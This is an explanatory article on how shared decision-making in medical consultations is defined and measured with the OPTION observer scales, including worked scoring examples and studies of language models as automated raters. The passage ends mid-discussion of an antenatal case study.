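# How often shared decision-making happens in recorded medical consultations, and how to measure it when the adviser is an AI

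## What shared decision-making is and what would count as evidence of it

In shared decision-making, a clinician and a patient compare the reasonable medical options together and, once the patient understands them, choose in light of what matters to the patient. Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues (2012), in *Shared Decision Making*, trace the earliest mention of the idea to a 1982 report on health care decisions by a US presidential commission on medical ethics. Policy makers have promoted it since. To find out how often it happens, researchers record consultations (single meetings between a patient and a clinician) and train observers to score the recordings, or they give patients a questionnaire afterwards. The two methods tend to give very different results, and a similar puzzle arises when a person accepts advice from an AI system.

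### The definition

Charles, Gafni and Whelan (1997), in *Shared decision-making in the medical encounter*, thought that earlier writers had defined shared decision-making poorly and loosely. They proposed four characteristics: at least a physician and a patient take part, both share information, both take steps to build a consensus about the preferred treatment, and they agree on the treatment to carry out. They had in mind life-threatening illnesses with several possible treatments whose outcomes are uncertain.

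Agreement is the easiest of these characteristics to hear on a recording, but probably the least informative. A patient can agree wholeheartedly to a plan the physician worked out alone, and two people can go through the options carefully and still disagree. Evidence of shared decision-making therefore has to come mostly from how they share information and build consensus, which is harder to identify.

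*A three-talk model for shared decision making* (Elwyn, Durand and colleagues, 2017) is an attempt to define shared decision-making by what a clinician does in conversation, divided into three kinds of talk. In team talk, the clinician tells the patient that there is a choice, offers support in making it and asks about the patient's goals. Option talk compares the alternatives, including their benefits and harms. In decision talk, the clinician asks what matters most to the patient, and the two make a choice that reflects the answer. The three usually happen in this order, but the conversation can return to an earlier stage and can take place over several visits.

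In the 2012 version of the model, Elwyn and colleagues describe how a patient's preferences are meant to change from initial preferences, which the patient brings into the room, to informed preferences, which the patient holds after learning what the options involve. They call the process in between deliberation, in which the patient considers the pros and cons and imagines the futures that each option might lead to. A patient who arrives wanting an operation and leaves with one booked has not necessarily deliberated.

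The model draws on input from a fairly narrow group of people. The 2017 revision used 19 invited experts, one survey with 153 respondents and another with 316 doctors, and only 7 of the 153 described themselves as patients. One expert complained that a draft no longer made clear that there is a decision to be made, and the team then put "indicate choice" back among the tasks of team talk. This matters for measurement because patients who do not know there is a choice cannot take part in making it.

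Informed consent requires less than shared decision-making. It is the permission a patient gives for a treatment after the clinician has explained what it involves and what might go wrong. Courts in some countries also expect the clinician to mention reasonable alternatives, but consent still does not require anyone to ask what the patient hopes for. *Shared Decision Making* describes sharing as going beyond giving patients information to honouring their informed preferences.

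A clinician can obtain consent and still decide alone. *Clinical Decision Making and Outcome in Routine Care*, the protocol of a study of people with severe mental illness, describes three models of treatment decisions. In the paternalistic model, the doctor gives the patient the minimum information that informed consent requires, deliberates alone or with other doctors, and decides. In the informed model, the doctor gives the patient all the medical information, and the patient deliberates and decides without the doctor. In the shared model, the doctor provides medical information, the patient must tell the doctor their preferences, and both deliberate and decide.

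Shared decision-making does not require patients to make the whole decision themselves. Elwyn and colleagues note that patients may want to know the options without wanting full responsibility for choosing. A patient who says "I care most about staying at home, so what would you do?" has told the clinician a priority the clinician could not have known, and a recommendation based on that priority is compatible with sharing the decision.

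### One knee, two reasonable treatments

Shared decision-making is most useful when a decision is preference-sensitive, meaning that there is more than one reasonable option and the best one depends on what the patient values. A standard example is choosing a treatment for knee osteoarthritis, the gradual breakdown of cartilage in the joint. A surgeon can replace the joint with an artificial one, or the patient can follow a programme of physiotherapy and exercise, usually with pain medication and advice on weight.

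Emery (2015), in *Knee Replacement Surgery Works, but So Can Nonsurgical Techniques*, reported a Danish trial in which 85% of patients who had a knee replacement showed a clinically significant improvement after one year, compared with 67% of those who received only exercise, insoles, medication, education and dietary advice. The surgical patients followed the same programme after their operation, so the trial tested surgery as an addition to it. There were 24 serious adverse events in the surgical group and 6 in the other, according to HCPLive's *Total knee replacement outperforms nonsurgical treatments*, and most of the non-surgical patients had still not had a knee replacement after one year. medwireNews reported that surgery kept its advantage in pain and function at two years. According to *Adaptation and Implementation of a Shared Decision-Making Tool*, about 20% of patients have continuing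 pain or dissatisfaction after a knee replacement.

So surgery offers more relief on average and a higher chance of serious harm. The trial cannot show how much risk the relief is worth to a particular person, or whether she can take weeks to recover this year. Health services have built tools for this comparison. Alberta Bone and Joint's *Patient Decision Making Tool for Knee OA* puts "have surgery" and "don't have surgery" in adjacent columns. One lists a pain reduction of about 27% from a targeted exercise programme, and the other lists much less pain for most people after a replacement. NICE, England's national guideline body, produced a similar *Decision support tool* (2024) for the health service.

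Whether knee replacement counts as a preference-sensitive decision depends on the definition. *The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making* reserves the term for decisions where the evidence shows no option to have a better outcome than any other. Knee replacement would not qualify, since the surgical patients improved more. *A randomized study of telephonic care support in populations at risk* uses the term more widely, to cover treatments whose risks and benefits differ in the near and the longer term. This wider usage seems more useful, because calling one outcome "better" overall requires someone to have already weighed pain relief against complications, and that weighing depends on the patient.

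There is also indirect evidence that patients' values do not currently determine treatment decisions. *Launching a virtual decision lab* reports that rates of knee replacement in the United States differ threefold between places, and the telephone-support study reports that neither diagnosis nor patients' preferences can explain the geographical variation in knee, hip and back surgery. Local habit among clinicians is an obvious possible explanation, but the rates alone are not enough to establish it.

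Many medical decisions are not like this. If bacteria have infected the joint, it needs draining and antibiotics at once, and taking time to compare options would do harm. For the same injury, whether the options are evenly balanced can depend on the patient. Surgery and physiotherapy are often equally promising for a torn cruciate ligament, but a very unstable knee needs the operation, and a professional athlete will usually be better off with it. Guidelines also put exercise, weight loss and medication ahead of knee replacement, so the options are not yet evenly balanced for someone who has tried none of them.

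Elwyn and colleagues concede that whether situations suitable for shared decision-making seem rare or common depends partly on how much importance one gives to individual preferences. A researcher who scores consultations for sharing therefore has to decide which ones contained a decision worth sharing. A low average means little if half the patients had a problem, such as an infected knee, that left no such decision to make.

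### Deciding and endorsing

Suppose a 68-year-old woman has severe wear in her right knee. In the first of two invented consultations, the surgeon shows her the X-ray and explains that the cartilage on the inner side has gone. "I'd replace the joint," he says. "There's a small risk of infection or a clot, and you'll need some weeks to get back on your feet. Shall I put you on the list?" She says, "Yes, let's do that."

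In the other, the surgeon shows her the same X-ray and says there are two reasonable options, a new joint or three months of supervised exercise. A new joint gives most people much more relief, but serious complications are more common, and about one patient in five is still in pain or unhappy with the result. Exercise helps many people, though less on average, and she could still have the operation later. He asks what she most wants to be able to do. She says she did an exercise class all last winter and still can't manage the stairs to her own bedroom, and that her daughter is staying until June and could look after her. "Then the operation fits, and this spring would be the time," he says. She says, "Yes, let's do that."

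Both women have the same operation, accept it in the same words, and have probably given valid consent. But only the woman who heard about the exercise programme had an alternative to compare the operation with, and only her circumstances entered into the choice. Judging by the conversation, the other woman endorsed a recommendation. Endorsement here means accepting a recommendation without weighing it against the alternatives and one's own aims.

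An endorsed treatment may still be the right one. The first woman might have chosen surgery after any amount of discussion, and her surgeon may have guessed that, but she has no protection if he guessed wrong.

The recording of her consultation does not quite prove that she only endorsed a decision, either. She may have read a leaflet, talked to her family doctor and made up her mind a month earlier. Elwyn and colleagues expect some deliberation to happen outside the consulting room. Deciding and endorsing happen in a person's mind over days or weeks, and a recording covers perhaps twenty minutes of talk. A recording can also make a decision look shared when it wasn't, since a clinician can recite two options to a patient who has stopped listening. *An absence of equipoise*, an analysis of surgeons' talk with women choosing between breast cancer operations, concludes that presenting comparable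 options does not necessarily lead to a shared decision, and that many surgeons went on to make authoritative recommendations anyway.

### Four things a study could measure

Researchers have not agreed on one test for shared decision-making. Wang, Stefanski and colleagues (2026), in *Shared decision-making and patient decision aids in knee osteoarthritis*, reviewed 69 studies of decisions about knee osteoarthritis and counted 29 outcome measures. Much of that variety arises because researchers are asking four separate yes-or-no questions, whose answers can differ.

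One kind of evidence is what was said in the consultation. Studies of recordings and transcripts usually assess this with an observer-rated measure, a checklist that trained raters apply to the talk. They can establish whether the clinician mentioned a second option or asked about the patient's goals. The *Observer OPTION 5 Manual* (Elwyn, Grande and Barr, 2018) gives raters sample phrases for each level of effort. "I think you are happy with option A; let's do that" counts as a minimal effort to bring the patient's preferences into the decision. If the clinician makes the same assumption but then asks whether it is right, the effort counts as moderate. The difference is small, but the question gives the patient a chance to say no.

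Researchers learn how the patient felt from patient-reported measures, which are questionnaires she fills in about the consultation. Only she can say whether she felt listened to, but she is much less reliable on what was missing. The woman who heard only about surgery may sincerely report that her surgeon explained her options, because she has no way of knowing that there was another one.

Another possible sign of shared decision-making is a fit between the choice and the patient's informed values. To test it, researchers have to find out what the patient knows and cares about, and compare both with the treatment she chose. The Decision Quality Instrument, which Wang and colleagues found in 15 of their 69 studies, does roughly this, and a higher score means more knowledge and a closer match between values and treatment. It suits trials that compare patients who get a decision aid (a leaflet,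 video or program that sets out the options with their benefits and harms) with patients who don't. A good match doesn't prove that the decision was shared, because a clinician who decides alone will match some patients' values by luck or experience, and patients may adjust what they say they value to suit a treatment they have already accepted.

Whether the patient's view changed the outcome is the hardest thing to establish, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. A recording occasionally comes close to showing this, as when the clinician proposes surgery, the patient objects and the plan changes. When the two agree from the start, as in both invented consultations, the recording cannot show whether the patient's values supported the plan or never came into it. Researchers can get better evidence from experiments that randomly assign people to hear a recommendation or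 not, or to receive different advice, and measure how far their choices follow it. *The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making* describes a randomised study of this kind in a simulated decision. Because the result is a group average, it can show that advice changed people's choices but not which of them had weighed it.

### How the measurements can mislead

Anyone who relies on observers needs to know their inter-rater reliability, which is how closely two raters agree when they independently score the same consultations. The usual statistic is the intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and a value near 0 means almost none. Elwyn and colleagues consider anything above 0.6 reasonable in their manual.

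Kölker, Topp and colleagues (2018), in *Psychometric properties of the German version of Observer OPTION5*, had two raters score 79 German consultations. Agreement was high for the total score (0.82) but ranged from 0.45 to 0.77 on single items. The raters agreed least on whether the physician had told the patient that there was a decision to make. One heard no effort to do so in 30 of the consultations (on a first listening), and the other heard none in 61. High agreement on the total score can therefore hide substantial disagreement about a basic question. Even when raters agree, their scores may be wrong, because two raters with the same training can miss the same things.

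A ceiling effect occurs when so many answers sit at the top of a scale that it can no longer distinguish good from very good. This is mostly a concern with patients' questionnaires. Observers' scores can instead cluster near the bottom. In the sample that Kölker and colleagues studied, the average was about 12 out of 100 and neither rater gave the highest mark on any item, so the scale had little room to separate poor consultations from very poor ones.

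A halo effect occurs when a good general impression of a person raises the ratings of specific things that person did. A patient who found her surgeon kind and unhurried may give him full marks for explaining the alternatives even though he mentioned none. A warm voice on a recording can also influence raters, but they have a checklist and a second rater, and they can replay the passage.

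## How observers score a recorded consultation

OPTION, short for "observing patient involvement", is a widely used observer-rated measure. Glyn Elwyn and colleagues published the original 12-item version, OPTION-12, in 2003 and revised it in 2005. A five-item version, OPTION-5, followed in 2013. With either version, a rater listens to a consultation, scores the clinician from 0 to 4 on each item and converts the scores into a total from 0 to 100.

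### Twelve items, then five

The items of OPTION-12 follow the course of a decision. The clinician points out that a problem needs a decision, says there is more than one way to deal with it, asks how the patient likes to receive information, lists the options and explains their pros and cons. The clinician also asks what the patient expected and fears, checks that the patient has understood, invites questions and asks how involved the patient wants to be. At the end, the clinician says it is time to decide (or to wait) and offers to review the decision later. The *OPTION Rater Manual* (Elwyn, Edwards and colleagues, 2005) assigns 0 to behaviour the rater does not observe, 1 to a perfunctory attempt, 2 to the baseline level of skill, 3 to a good performance and 4 to a very good one.

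The marks can add up to 48, so the rater divides the sum by 48 and multiplies by 100 to get a score out of 100. Becerra-Perez, Menear and colleagues (2016), in *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*, used OPTION-12 on 258 consultations in Canadian family practices. They divided the sum by 12 and multiplied by 25, which gives the same result. Each extra mark adds about 2 points. A clinician who made a perfunctory attempt at all twelve behaviours would score 25, and one who showed baseline skill on all of them would score 50.

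Many consultations cover several problems, and OPTION-12 raters choose one to score, called the "index problem". Elwyn and colleagues tell them to pick the problem on which the clinician involved the patient most, because the aim is to find out what the clinician is able to do. The patient may therefore have had much less say in the other problems than the score suggests.

OPTION-12's developers describe it as a measure of how far clinicians involve patients, and their manual says it does not evaluate who takes control. They found it too difficult to rate two people on one scale and chose the clinician, partly because the clinician has more power and patients are unlikely to take part unless the clinician gives them the opportunity. They acknowledge that the patient's contribution needs a separate measure. The later manual calls OPTION-5 a measure of shared decision-making, but raters still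 score only the clinician's effort.

Elwyn and colleagues explain in that manual that they made the shorter version because they wanted something more specific to shared decision-making. Several of the original items reward good communication of any kind. A surgeon who offers only one operation can still ask what the patient expected, ask about her fears, check that she has understood and invite questions. At the baseline level of skill that earns 8 marks out of 48, or about 17 out of 100, without any mention of a second treatment. The same surgeon would earn little or nothing on OPTION-5, because its items are about options and what the patient makes of them. In plain words, the clinician:

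1. says or confirms that there is more than one option, or that there is a decision to make;
2. promises to help the patient become informed and think the options through;
3. gives information about the options, or checks that the patient understands them;
4. asks what the patient thinks of the options, and is supportive of the answer;
5. works the patient's preferences into the decision.

Raters mark each item from 0 for no effort to 4 for exemplary effort. The marks add up to 20 at most, and the rater multiplies the sum by 5 to get a score out of 100. A clinician can also earn marks when the patient brings up an alternative, as long as the clinician agrees that it deserves thought. If the patient has already read a decision aid at home, raters can take that into account, provided the clinician helps her think it over. When a decision takes several visits to the same clinician, raters use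 the best mark on each item across the visits.

Elwyn and colleagues suggest a procedure for consultations with more than one decision. One rater goes through the recording and notes when the talk about each decision starts and stops, so that both raters score the same stretch. The two then score five consultations independently, compare their marks and discuss how they interpreted particular phrases. If their intraclass correlation is above 0.6, they score the remaining recordings. Otherwise, they repeat the exercise. Researchers can score one decision or all of them, but have to say which they did and why.

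### One consultation, scored twice

Suppose a 58-year-old man sees his family doctor for blood test results. The consultation and its figures are invented, and the scores are based on the sample phrases in the OPTION-5 manual.

"Your cholesterol's on the high side," a doctor tells a patient, "and there are two ways to bring it down. You can take a statin every day, or you can work on your diet and exercise and leave the tablets for now. Out of a hundred men like you, about fifteen would have a heart attack or a stroke in the next ten years. With a statin it's about eleven, but some people get muscle aches. Changing your diet won't give you aches, though it usually does less for your cholesterol. What do you think?" The patient says he isn't keen on a daily tablet, because his father ended up on a dozen of them. "I understand," the doctor says. "I'll send the prescription to the pharmacy and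 we'll see how you get on."

The doctor gets 1 for raising the options, because the manual lists "a couple of ways" as an example of minimal effort, and the phrase doesn't tell the man that he has a choice to make. He gets 0 for support, because he never offers to help the man think it through. He gets 2 for information, because he describes the benefits and harms of both options and roughly how likely they are, but doesn't check whether the man has followed. He gets 1 for asking about preferences, because he asks only "What do you think?" and replies only "I understand." He gets 0 on the last item, because he prescribes a daily tablet just after the man has said he doesn't want one. The scores add up to 4 out of a possible 20, which is rescaled to 20 out of 100.

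Now suppose the doctor instead begins, "Your cholesterol's on the high side, and there's a choice to make about it. You could take a statin, or you could work on diet and exercise first. Both are reasonable. They have different advantages, and people in your position don't all choose the same thing, so it's worth comparing them. It can be a lot to take in, so we'll go through it step by step." He gives the same figures and then asks, "Does that make sense? Shall I go over any of it again?" The man says he has followed it. The doctor then asks, "Does anything about either option worry you, or appeal to you?"

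The man talks about his father's tablets and says he has been meaning to lose weight anyway. "So you could see yourself doing either," the doctor says, "but you'd sooner try the diet first, because you don't want a daily tablet unless you really need one. Have I got that right?" The man says yes, and they book another blood test for the spring.

The doctor now gets a 3 for raising the options, because he explains why they are worth comparing. He might have got a 4 if he had also said that he wanted to hear what mattered most to the man. He gets a 2 for support because he offers a basic phrase of reassurance, and he would have scored higher with a fuller promise to help the man work out what suited him. His score for information rises to 3 because he checks that the man has understood. For a 4, he could have shown the risks in a picture or asked the man to explain them in his own words. He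 gets a 3 for asking about preferences in a way that invites the man to say both what worries him and what appeals to him. He gets another 3 for summing up the man's preference and the reason for it, then checking that he got it right. The five scores add up to 14, which converts to a total of 70.

Most of the 50-point difference comes from a few sentences around the facts, which are the same in both consultations. The item on information accounts for only 5 points, and the largest gain, 15 points, comes from the doctor acting on what the man said. The doctor could also have scored 70 if the man had chosen the statin, because OPTION-5 doesn't favour either treatment. The patient still affects the score indirectly. If the man had said "whatever you think, doctor", the doctor would have had to work harder to find a preference to act on.

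Another trained rater could reasonably disagree with some of these marks. "We'll go through it step by step" is close to "Let's work together", which the manual lists as minimal effort. A rater who gave it a 1 would get a final score of 65.

### Where raters disagree

Kölker and colleagues' raters had the most trouble with the item on raising the options. Selvaraj, Yen and colleagues report something similar for 287 American consultations about breast cancer surgery in *Automating the Observer OPTION-5 measure of shared decision making*, published online in 2025. Their two raters had an intraclass correlation of 0.77 for the total score, 0.74 for information about the options, 0.61 for asking about preferences, 0.54 for working preferences into the decision, 0.44 for raising the options and 0.34 for offering support. The total is above the 0.6 threshold, but three of the five items are below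 it.

Part of the trouble is how the marks are defined. On *The Observer OPTION 5 Measure*, the one-page score sheet, a 1 means that effort to communicate "could be implied or interpreted". Choosing between 0 and 1 therefore requires interpretation, and when scores are low, many of the marks are 0s and 1s.

Clinicians also raise options in ways that are hard to classify. *Characterizing How Pediatric Clinicians Create Choice Awareness When Performing Shared Decision-Making* analyzes 34 decisions from 21 videotaped consultations and describes two approaches. Some clinicians say at the start that there are several options. Others recommend one and let alternatives come up as needed. Suppose a doctor recommends an inhaler, the child's mother hesitates, and the doctor says "well, we could also wait a few weeks". One rater may think the doctor is confirming that there is an alternative, while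 another may think he is responding to an objection.

Total scores are more reliable than scores on single items because some of the coders' disagreements cancel out when the items are added. Becerra-Perez and colleagues report intraclass correlations between 0.68 and 0.95 among the four coders in their study, who used OPTION-12. That level of agreement is good enough to compare the average scores of two groups of consultations.

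Scores also depend on the kind of recording. *Comparison of audio vs. audio + video* (Gionfriddo, Branda and colleagues, 2018) describes a small experiment using 15 videotaped consultations between cancer patients and their clinicians. The researchers chose consultations in which both people agreed afterwards that they had made a decision, and found 41 decisions in them. Four trained raters were randomly assigned some consultations to score with video and sound and others with sound only. Two raters independently scored each consultation in each format.

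The average OPTION-5 score was 21.8 with sound only and 17.5 with sound and picture. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.4 to 8.2 points, so the true difference could be negligible or about twice the observed 4.3 points. The gap came mainly from the scores for raising the options and giving information about them, which clinicians do mostly through speech. Scores for supporting the patient were almost identical, even though a clinician can show support with a look or a nod. Gionfriddo and colleagues didn't interview the raters and can't explain this pattern. Raters may score an explanation higher when they can't see the clinician reading it from a screen.

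It isn't clear whether the audio or the video scores are closer to the truth, and raters agreed about 60% of the time with either. Fifteen consultations at one cancer centre aren't enough to establish the size of the effect. But a difference of a few points between a study that used audio and one that used video may come entirely from the recording format rather than the clinicians.

### Language models as raters

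Two trained people have to listen to every consultation, which is slow and expensive, so OPTION is used mostly in research. A language model can read a transcript in seconds, and Selvaraj and colleagues tested whether it can also score one. Elwyn, a co-author, owns the copyright in OPTION-5, so the test was not independent.

The researchers used 40 of the 287 transcripts to develop the prompt, or instructions for the model, and kept 247 for the test. The prompt described the setting and the five items, gave sample phrases for each mark from the manual, and told the model to ignore talk unrelated to breast surgery. For each item, the model had to list the lines where the item occurred, give each line a mark and briefly explain why. On the 40 development transcripts, scores from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had a correlation of only 0.22 with the human average when the prompt contained bare definitions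 and asked for one item at a time. The model tended to mislabel examples of the other four items as the one being scored. Asking for all five items at once and adding the sample phrases raised the correlation to 0.50.

The transcripts averaged 488 lines, and the researchers cut each one into 120-line segments because models tend to do worse with long texts. They gave an item an overall mark of 0 only if the model had marked it 0 in every segment. Otherwise they averaged its marks above 0.

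This rule can make a score too high or too low. If the model wrongly gives one segment a 2, for moderate effort, and the other three a 0, the surgeon gets a 2 rather than a 0. If a surgeon scores 3 for introducing the options skilfully at the start, then 1 for each of two passing mentions later, the average is 1.7, although a human rater would probably give a 3. Splitting the transcript can also separate a question about the patient's preferences from the options it refers to.

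The table gives the correlations for the 247 test transcripts. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, even if one set is always higher.

| OPTION-5 item | Two human raters | GPT-4o and human average | Gemini 1.5 Pro and human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the options | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Offering support | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Information about the options | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
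| Asking about preferences | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Working preferences into the decision | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Total | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

GPT-4o's correlation of 0.64 with the human scores is a fair result, but clearly below what another trained person would be expected to reach. Selvaraj and colleagues conclude that the model achieved 83% of what was possible, treating the correlation of 0.77 between the two human raters as a ceiling. This seems too generous, because they compared the model with the average of the two raters, which is more accurate than either rater alone. If the raters' errors are independent, a third human as good as the other two would correlate with that average at about 0.82, and a model that scored every consultation perfectly would reach about 0.93.

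The results for individual items are more worrying than the total. On raising the options, a third human would reach about 0.62 by the same calculation, while GPT-4o reached 0.17, so disagreement between the human raters can't explain most of the shortfall. On information about the options, where the humans agreed best, neither model got above 0.4. These two items record whether the patient had anything to compare the surgeon's proposal with, so a model that does poorly on them is not much use for telling whether the patient made a decision or only endorsed the proposal, even if its totals look reasonable.

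Some of the gap may exist because the human raters listened to the recordings, while the models had only the words. But the sample probably also raised the models' correlation with the human scores, because it included many very good and very poor consultations, which are easy to tell apart. It came from a trial of decision aids in which some of the surgeons had training. The human scores averaged 54, with 30% of consultations at 25 or below and 35% at 75 or above. In Kölker and colleagues' sample the average was about 12, and a model that made errors of the same size there would have a lower correlation.

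GPT-4o also scored too high, by an average of 0.25 marks per item, or about 6 points on the 100-point scale. One human rater was more generous than the other by 0.10 marks, or 2.5 points. A constant bias matters little when comparing two groups scored by the same model, but when a model's average is compared with an older human average, the change of rater alone would look like an improvement in care.

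The models were better at comparing surgeons than at comparing consultations. When the researchers averaged each surgeon's scores, the correlation with the human raters was 0.88 for Gemini and 0.75 for GPT-4o, though there were only 12 surgeons. Averaging cancels some of the errors on single consultations. So a hospital might be able to use such a model to notice that a surgeon rarely involves patients, even if it couldn't yet trust the model's score for a single consultation.

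GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and OpenAI and Google have replaced them several times since. A newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5, did better in *AI-Simulated Patients for Training Shared Decision-Making* (Herschbach, 2026). Medical students and physicians in Germany spent 20 minutes typing to a simulated patient with either prostate cancer or depression. GPT-5 and a human expert independently scored 61 of these chats with OPTION-12. The intraclass correlation between their total scores was 0.86, higher than that between the two human raters who used OPTION-5 in the breast cancer study.

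Typed chats are easier to score than recordings of real consultations, though, because there is no tone of voice to miss and nobody talks over anyone else. The model and the expert also worked from exactly the same text. The participants had just seen a chart of the steps of shared decision-making, which may have led them to make each step explicit. The study had only one human rater, so it can't show how closely a second expert would have agreed.

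GPT-5 also scored too high. It averaged 25.2 marks out of 48 compared with the expert's 23.2, or about 4 points more on the 100-point scale, and it gave the higher total in 42 of the 61 chats. The gap was largest on the item for saying that there is more than one way to deal with the problem, where GPT-5 averaged 3.2 and the expert 2.6. GPT-5's scores may have been higher partly because the researchers had told it to rate from the patient's perspective.

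Herschbach examined the three chats with the biggest disagreements. In one, the physician explained the effects and side effects of medication but not of the other treatments. The expert rated this as a minimal attempt to explain the pros and cons of the options, while GPT-5 rated it as done to a good standard. In another, the patient raised concerns without being asked, and GPT-5 credited the physician. That is a serious mistake for a measure of the clinician's behaviour, because an indifferent physician can then score well if the patient is talkative.

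Real consultations were much harder for the model in *Prompting is not enough* (Modenesi, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The study used 21 recordings of surgeons talking to the families of 19 children who had scoliosis, a curvature of the spine, along with other long-term conditions. Coders marked every occurrence of 12 behaviours from a different checklist, such as explaining risks or asking about the family's values, in 7,566 short segments of talk. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

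The human coders averaged 0.70 across the behaviours. Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model that the hospital could run on its own computers to protect the families' privacy, averaged 0.14 working only from a description of the behaviours. A much simpler statistical model trained on the coders' labels scored 0.23, and a combination of the two scored 0.24. These figures are not comparable with the OPTION correlations, because finding the right few seconds of talk is far harder than scoring a whole consultation. Qwen 2.5 is also a 2024 model, and the researchers used a compressed version of it.

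Qwen's kappa varied widely between behaviours. It was 0.40 for risks, which tend to come with recognisable words such as "infection", but 0.10 for the family's preferences and values. For confirming that the family had understood, it was 0.01, compared with 0.61 for the human coders. Modenesi and colleagues suggest that some behaviours are exchanges between two people, such as a surgeon checking something and a parent replying, and can't be identified from topic words alone. They didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, it would be a problem for automated scoring, because much of shared decision-making consists of exchanges.

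They also describe one way such studies can overstate their results. Two of the children appeared in two recordings each, and a model trained on one recording and tested on the other would already have been exposed to how that family and surgeon talk. Worked examples in a prompt can cause the same problem. Modenesi and colleagues found that some of theirs came from patients in the test, so they excluded the affected results. With so few patients, a handful of familiar conversations can noticeably improve a score.

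*Developing an AI framework to automatically detect shared decision-making in patient-doctor conversations* (2025) uses language models instead of a checklist. The researchers trained the models to estimate how well each reply fits what the other person has just said, and turned the estimates into a "conversational alignment" score. Some versions of the score were related to OPTION-12 totals, and others to decisional conflict, a questionnaire measure of how unsure patients feel about a decision. But the researchers tried several models and ways of calculating the score, and different combinations were related to different outcomes, so some of these relationships may be due to chance. It is also doubtful that alignment is the right thing to measure, because a patient who says "yes, let's do that" to the only treatment offered has given a reply that fits perfectly.

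Researchers have also begun to use language models to score AI advisers. *MedConsultBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI systems that conduct medical consultations, includes an index of shared decision-making. A language model judges whether the system asks about the patient's values, preferences or lifestyle, presents more than one reasonable option with pros and cons, and explains things like side effects and cost in plain language. The judge reads a summary of the conversation around the decision points instead of the full transcript. This saves reading, but a summary can easily leave out a short question like "Did I get that right?", which can earn an extra mark on OPTION-5.

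## What the scores from routine consultations show

Observers who score ordinary consultations usually find little shared decision-making. The largest review of OPTION scores covers 174 studies and almost 20,000 consultations (it counts four studies twice because they used both versions of the measure). When researchers had not tried to raise the scores, consultations averaged 25.1 out of 100 on OPTION-12 and 31.8 on OPTION-5. The OPTION-12 average is about what a clinician would score for a perfunctory attempt at every item.

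Two other reviews found similar or lower scores. *Assessments of the extent to which health-care providers involve patients* (Couët, Desroches and colleagues, 2013) collected 33 studies and found an average score of 23 without an intervention. *To what extent do general practitioners involve patients in decision-making?* (Ubbink, Shamoun and colleagues, 2025) found a median score of 16 across 21 studies of general practitioners without special training. The study averages ranged from 1.5 to 57.2, and all but one were below 30.

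The agreement between the reviews is weaker evidence than it appears, because they share many of their studies. The largest review includes the studies that Couët and colleagues had found, and Ubbink and colleagues exchanged search results with the team preparing it.

### What the pooled averages mean

The largest review combined the average score from each study, rather than pooling all the consultations, using a random-effects model. This model assumes that every study has its own true average and estimates the mean of those true averages. It gives each study a weight of 1/(s² + τ²), where s is the standard error of the study's average, which shrinks as the study gets bigger, and τ is the standard deviation of the true averages across studies.

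When τ is much larger than s, all studies count almost equally. The published confidence interval for OPTION-12, 22.1 to 28.2 across 76 groups of consultations, implies that τ is about 14 points. If scores within a study vary by about as much, a study of 350 consultations gets only about 5% more weight than a study of 20. The figure of 25.1 is therefore close to a plain average of study averages, and is a better guide to the typical study than to the typical patient.

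The reviewers also report heterogeneity (I²) of 99.7%. I² is the share of the variation between study averages that reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance in which consultations each one recorded. Leaving out any single study hardly changed it, so no single outlier is responsible. I² doesn't measure how large the differences are, and even small ones produce a high value when each study is precise. The standard deviation of the true averages, τ, is more useful for judging their size. If the true averages roughly follow a bell curve, a τ of 14 puts most of them between 0 and about 52. The same calculation for OPTION-5 gives a range from 0 to about 66.

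So a hospital can't use 25 as an estimate of its own clinics' scores. The narrow confidence interval means only that the middle of a very wide spread of scores is probably in the twenties. Even that depends on which studies published enough figures to pool, which were 71 of the 106 that used OPTION-12 and 41 of the 68 that used OPTION-5.

### What clinicians leave out

A total of 10 or 25 could come from doing everything badly or from doing a few things adequately and skipping the rest. Most studies in the largest review did not publish their marks for every item, but *Shared Decision‐Making and Body Mass Index in Australian Antenatal Care* (Hawke, Sweet and Considine, 2024) gives both raters' OPTION-12 marks for each of 26 consultations at two Melbourne hospitals. In these consultations, twelve midwives and doctors talked with pregnant women about matters such as blood tests, vaccination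 and how to give birth.

The scores ranged from 0 to 24. Hawke and colleagues give the average as 9, though the scores in their table average 9.9. No clinician got a 3 or a 4 on any item. The table below shows the average mark for each behaviour across both raters. (The percentages in the published paper are about twice as high as they should be, because they divide the marks of two raters by the maximum for one.)

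| Behaviour of the clinician | Average mark out of 4 |
|---|---|
| Says that a problem needs a decision | 1.42 |
| Says there is more than one way to deal with it | 0.90 |
| Lists the options | 0.75 |
| Explains their pros and cons | 0.62 |
| Says it is time to decide, or to wait | 0.35 |
| Offers to review the decision later | 0.35 |
| Asks what the woman expects | 0.15 |
| Asks what she fears | 0.15 |
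| Invites questions | 0.04 |
| Asks how she likes to receive information | 0.02 |
| Checks that she has understood | 0.02 |
| Asks how involved she wants to be | 0.00 |

The four highest-scoring items are all things the clinician tells the woman, and every item that requires asking her something scores near the bottom. Couët and colleagues describe a similar pattern across their studies, where few clinicians consistently tried to involve patients and even fewer adjusted care to patients' preferences.

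Two items in OPTION-12 are arguably too demanding, but they explain very little of the low scores in Melbourne. Without them, the average there would rise from 9.9 to 11.9. The items cover asking a patient how she would like to receive information, such as by leaflet or video, and how involved she wants to be. Clinicians hardly ever ask either question. In Mongilardi, Montori and colleagues (2013), *Clinicians’ Involvement of Patients in Decision Making*, a video study of public and private practice, no physician asked about the preferred level of involvement, and only two got any marks for asking about the form of the information. A clinician who did everything else perfectly but skipped these two items would score 83.

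Hawke and colleagues compare two of the conversations in detail. In both, a consultant obstetrician discussed inducing labour with a woman who had given birth before. One of the women, Elise, had said earlier in her appointment that she wanted to avoid a caesarean. Her obstetrician recommended an induction at 39 to 40 weeks, explained the recommendation by referring to that wish, and asked whether it seemed reasonable. Elise said she would like to see whether her body went into labour naturally, but she wasn't opposed to an induction. This consultation scored 24, the highest in the study.

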